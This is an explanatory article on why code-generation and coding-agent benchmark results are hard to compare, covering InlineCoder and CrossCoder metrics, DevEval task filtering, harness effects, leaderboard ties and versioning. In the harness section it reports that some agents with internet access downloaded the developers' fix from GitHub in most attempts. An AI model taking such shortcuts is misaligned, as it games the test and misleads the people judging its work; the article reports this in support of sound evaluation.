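Two systems tested on the same benchmarks can be impossible to compare if their papers report different metrics. InlineCoder, published in January 2026, and CrossCoder, published that September, both help a model write functions for existing Python projects. CrossCoder also searches the outside libraries that a project uses. Both teams used DevEval and RepoExec. Hu and colleagues reported only similarity scores for InlineCoder because they found test results unstable, while *Beyond Repository Boundaries* reports CrossCoder's pass@1 and pass@3.

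### What the two sets of results show

These are InlineCoder's scores on the 355 functions in RepoExec. The first number in each cell is the highest score among the five rival methods, and the second is InlineCoder's:

| Model | Exact match (%) | Edit similarity | BLEU | Identifier overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85, 2.22 | 54.63, 62.01 | 31.57, 43.41 | 72.50, 72.84 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.69, 2.54 | 56.75, 59.20 | 36.13, 37.53 | 71.17, 71.26 |
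| GPT-5-mini | 0.00, 0.00 | 40.19, 49.27 | 14.88, 29.06 | 57.63, 57.65 |

InlineCoder has the highest edit similarity and BLEU with every model, also on DevEval, so it probably makes generated code look more like the developers' code.

Exact match is much less informative. GPT-5-mini didn't reproduce any RepoExec function exactly with any method, so the score can't be used to rank methods for that model. DeepSeek-V3's rise from 0.85% to 2.22% is the largest on RepoExec, but it is only about five functions. No whole number of functions out of 355 gives 2.22%, so the total may have been slightly different. On DevEval, the same model's exact match rose from 11.45% to 11.56%, or two functions out of 1,825.

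The identifier scores are the most surprising, because InlineCoder is meant to make models use code that a project already has. On RepoExec, they rose by at most 0.34 points, even though the generated code came to resemble the reference much more closely. The draft that InlineCoder puts in the prompt may be part of the reason. When Hu and colleagues removed it in a test with DeepSeek-V3 on DevEval, edit similarity fell by 11.4 points and identifier overlap by only 1.7. Counting the reference's calls to other project functions gives a slightly more favourable result. On DevEval, DeepSeek-V3 reproduced 71.86% of these calls with InlineCoder and 70.45% with RepoCoder, an older method that searches the project for similar code.

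InlineCoder's headline gains also don't match its detailed results. Hu and colleagues say that on RepoExec it beat the strongest competing method by an average of 29.73% on exact match, 20.82% on edit similarity and 49.34% on BLEU. Averaging the three models' relative gains from the table gives 13.5% for edit similarity and 45.6% for BLEU. The same average can't be calculated for exact match, because GPT-5-mini scored zero with both methods and its relative gain is therefore undefined.

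CrossCoder's results are closer to what a programmer wants to know, but some of its leads are small too. With GPT-OSS-20B, 43.55% of its RepoExec functions passed, compared with 39.94% for Hydra, the best rival, from *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026). With Kimi-K2.5, its lead was only 0.44 percentage points, or about one and a half functions.

The choice of k can change how methods rank. On DevEval with GPT-OSS-20B, CrossCoder had the highest pass@1, at 30.28%, but its pass@3 of 33.30% was behind Hydra (34.97%) and RepoFormer (34.69%). CrossCoder's three attempts at a task were probably more alike than the other methods' attempts, so the second and third helped less.

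None of this shows whether InlineCoder or CrossCoder is better. The two papers have no model or headline score in common, and RepoCoder is the only rival that both tested. RepoCoder's results can't be used to compare the two, because there is no known way to convert edit similarity into pass rate and the teams ran it under different conditions. Hu and colleagues let each model use its full context window of at least 128,000 tokens, while CrossCoder's developers limited every prompt to 4,096. RepoCoder had the highest edit similarity of InlineCoder's rivals on DevEval with two of the three models, but the lowest pass rates of any retrieval method in CrossCoder's tests. This difference in ranking could be due to the scores used, the prompt limit or the choice of rivals.

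### The search for matching pass rates

Pass@1 results for InlineCoder with its original models would show whether it still leads when the generated code is tested. *TICoder* (2026) comes close to providing these results, since it runs DeepSeek-V3 on DevEval and uses the tests. However, it compares its own method with RepoCoder and five others, but not with InlineCoder.

Answering it would require testing 39,240 programs (six methods × three models × 2,180 functions). If each took a minute, the tests would cost only about $130 at the earlier price of 20 cents per machine-hour. Hu and colleagues have published their code and data, but anyone without the original outputs would also have to pay to generate them again.

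Deciding which DevEval tasks to count would be harder. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) found that 209 of the 1,825 reference solutions failed their own tests, but kept those tasks and counted them as failures for every method. *MRCoder* (2026) leaves out every task whose reference solution fails, which leaves 1,462. *RepoScope* (2025) starts with 1,874 tasks and drops those with failing solutions or wrong line numbers, leaving 1,742.

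Suppose a method solves the same 600 tasks in all three versions. Its pass@1 would be 32.9% out of 1,825 tasks, 34.4% out of 1,742 and 41.0% out of 1,462. That eight-point range is wider than CrossCoder's biggest lead over the best competing method on DevEval, 6.3 points. Comparisons within each paper can still be fair, because every method is tested on the same tasks.

These failures also make Hu and colleagues' complaint about unstable tests more believable. *MRCoder* notes that DevEval doesn't come with a fully reproducible test environment, so InlineCoder's setup was probably not the only problem. But the other researchers could still report pass rates, because they checked the reference solutions first. The complaint is also weaker for RepoExec, which provides an environment. *Rivet* (2026) chose both benchmarks because researchers can run their tests.

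### One label, different tests

Two pass@1 scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same tasks, tests, sampling settings and conditions. CrossCoder's pass@1 scores don't correspond to whole numbers of solved functions, so they must be averages over several samples, but the description of the experiments doesn't give the number of samples per task or the temperature.

An agent's score also depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic argues that two agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test". Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the benchmark's maintainers asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit their results with the correct time limits. OB-1 returned to first place, so the earlier limits had evidently not produced its lead, but it took the new run to show this.

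### Changing the harness

An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness, and leaderboards often list agents that differ in both. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same agent does. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Code and OpenCode, which are full products with many tools, and with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

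On the 45 hardest tasks, running the same agent again typically changed the result on 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed the result on 13%, and changing the model changed it on 26%. No harness was consistently best. On the other 447 tasks, which Liu and Han ran with four of the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

Some combinations of model and harness stood out. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. This is probably partly because OpenCode stopped when the model's response reached a length limit, whereas Claude Code asked the model to continue. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A harness developer who tests only one model could therefore draw conclusions that don't hold for other models.

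For some models, cost varied much more than success across harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt in Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as one in OpenCode in the first run and four times as much in the second, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took more steps in mini-SWE-agent, so it cost slightly more there than in Claude Code. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a similar Berkeley study, HarnessTax, in which the harness changed pass rates by only a few points but multiplied costs.

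A vendor's own harness doesn't seem to have a general advantage. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared vendors' harnesses with an independent one on 80 tasks, most of them from private projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the independent one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The independent harness cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5, though missing usage records make it uncertain which harness cost more with Opus.

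Arjmandi had to correct the cost results after publishing a first version. Some harnesses' input token counts include text that the provider has already processed, while others list that text separately. Arjmandi's software treated all harnesses alike and overstated some costs five- to eightfold.

A similar problem may affect the token counts in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), which tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most eight points, but the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness. With one of the models, Goose's total comes to about 750 tokens per turn, compared with 26,000 for OpenCode. Agents normally send the conversation so far with every turn, so Goose's total may include only part of its usage.

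The harness matters more when the model's context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a window of 20,480 tokens. When the harness shortened old tool output as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. With a larger window, the two versions of the harness had similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

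Other studies have found gaps of over 20 points between harnesses, but Liu and Han doubt that the harnesses caused all of the difference. In one study, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Small gaps can also appear in one run and not in another. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant if they had done only that run.

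### Ties at the top of Terminal-Bench

A leaderboard gives every agent its own rank, even when the differences between agents are too small to trust. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested which ranks on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard reflect a real difference. Going down the ranking, they grouped agents into tiers and started a new tier only when an agent did significantly worse than the leader of the current one. They estimated how large a difference chance could produce by repeatedly shuffling the agents' labels within each task. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, so that the risk of any false split was about 5%.

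The top ten agents all fell into one tier, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The same was true of the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, whose scores were within 3.6 points of each other. The test needed a difference of about 6.3 points to detect it 80% of the time. The benchmark has too few tasks, or too few attempts at each, to tell tied agents apart, so they may still differ in ability.

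Better tests don't necessarily produce a more reliable ranking. SWE-ABS's stricter tests reshuffled the top 30 submissions on SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues found that these tests reversed eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores differed, but that deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The changes in rank are therefore weak evidence about which neighbour is better. The stricter tests did help to identify the leading group, which shrank from 23 agents to five.

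When agents are tied on success, cost can be a better reason to choose one. Token use was recorded for six of the ten tied Terminal-Bench agents, and their median tokens per attempt varied by a factor of 7.3. In July 2026, the top two entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard were 0.7 points apart, but one cost $553 to run and the other $2,059.

### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Benchmarks also change, which makes old and new results hard to compare. Dong and colleagues examined the documents that seven AI companies published with 57 flagship models. On average, only a third of a model's agent results used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and harness as the results for the company's previous flagship.

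Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, deals with this through its version numbers. Each has three parts, and the part that changes tells users what to do with old results:

| Example | What has changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | The tasks, or the instructions, tools or resources that agents get | Rerun the agents |
| 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The tests, for example because one was too strict | Regrade the saved work |
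| 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Details such as documentation, or a package version that is now fixed | Reuse the scores |

Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours for every task, so its developers consider a rerun necessary. Version 2.1 corrected the resource limits of some tasks, so under the same rule it should have been numbered 3.0.

Anyone with task-by-task results can recalculate the average without the removed tasks, so removing tasks doesn't by itself require a rerun. But giving an agent more time can change what it does, and recalculating can't correct for that.

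The rule would also suit other benchmarks and similarity scores. If someone corrects a reference solution or changes how BLEU splits code into tokens, researchers can rescore the old outputs, but only if the original researchers saved them. A change to the prompt means the models have to write new code.

### What each paper should report

Baltes and colleagues wrote eight guidelines for software engineering studies that use language models. Among other things, they ask researchers to report exact model versions and settings, share prompts and logs, describe the software around the model, include an openly available model as a baseline, and check language models' output against human judgement. They cite a review of 85 conference papers, of which 18 used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced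 the original results.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that each leaderboard publish an audit trail describing how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how they checked for leaked solutions and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a separate score for that part. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions about the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore can't recalculate scores without the broken tasks.

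Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, but didn't describe what the benchmark contains or how anyone had checked it.

For agents, Vats and Golev want leaderboards to rank combinations of model and harness instead of models alone, and Liu and Han want every harness comparison to include a rerun. Dong and colleagues would replace ranks with tiers. Together with the problems in the InlineCoder and DevEval results, these proposals suggest a short list:

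| Type of score | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Any | Model version, prompt, context limit and temperature; number of tasks and the reason for leaving any out; number of runs and how much they varied |
| Similarity | The software and settings, including BLEU's smoothing and CodeBLEU's weights; whether comments and spacing count; exact matches as a number as well as a percentage; test results wherever tests exist |
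| Pass@k | Both k and n; the versions of the tests and the container; time and memory limits; how many reference solutions fail and how the score treats those tasks |
| Tests of an agent's work | Everything listed for pass@k, plus the harness and its version, internet access, crashed attempts, and tokens and cost with the method of counting |
| LLM judge | The judge's model version and prompt; whether it sees a reference solution; how often it accepts correct and wrong programs in a sample with known test results |

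Researchers should also publish the generated code, so that others can calculate missing scores without calling the models again. Anyone with a working environment could calculate pass rates from InlineCoder's outputs, and anyone could calculate edit similarity from CrossCoder's in a few minutes.
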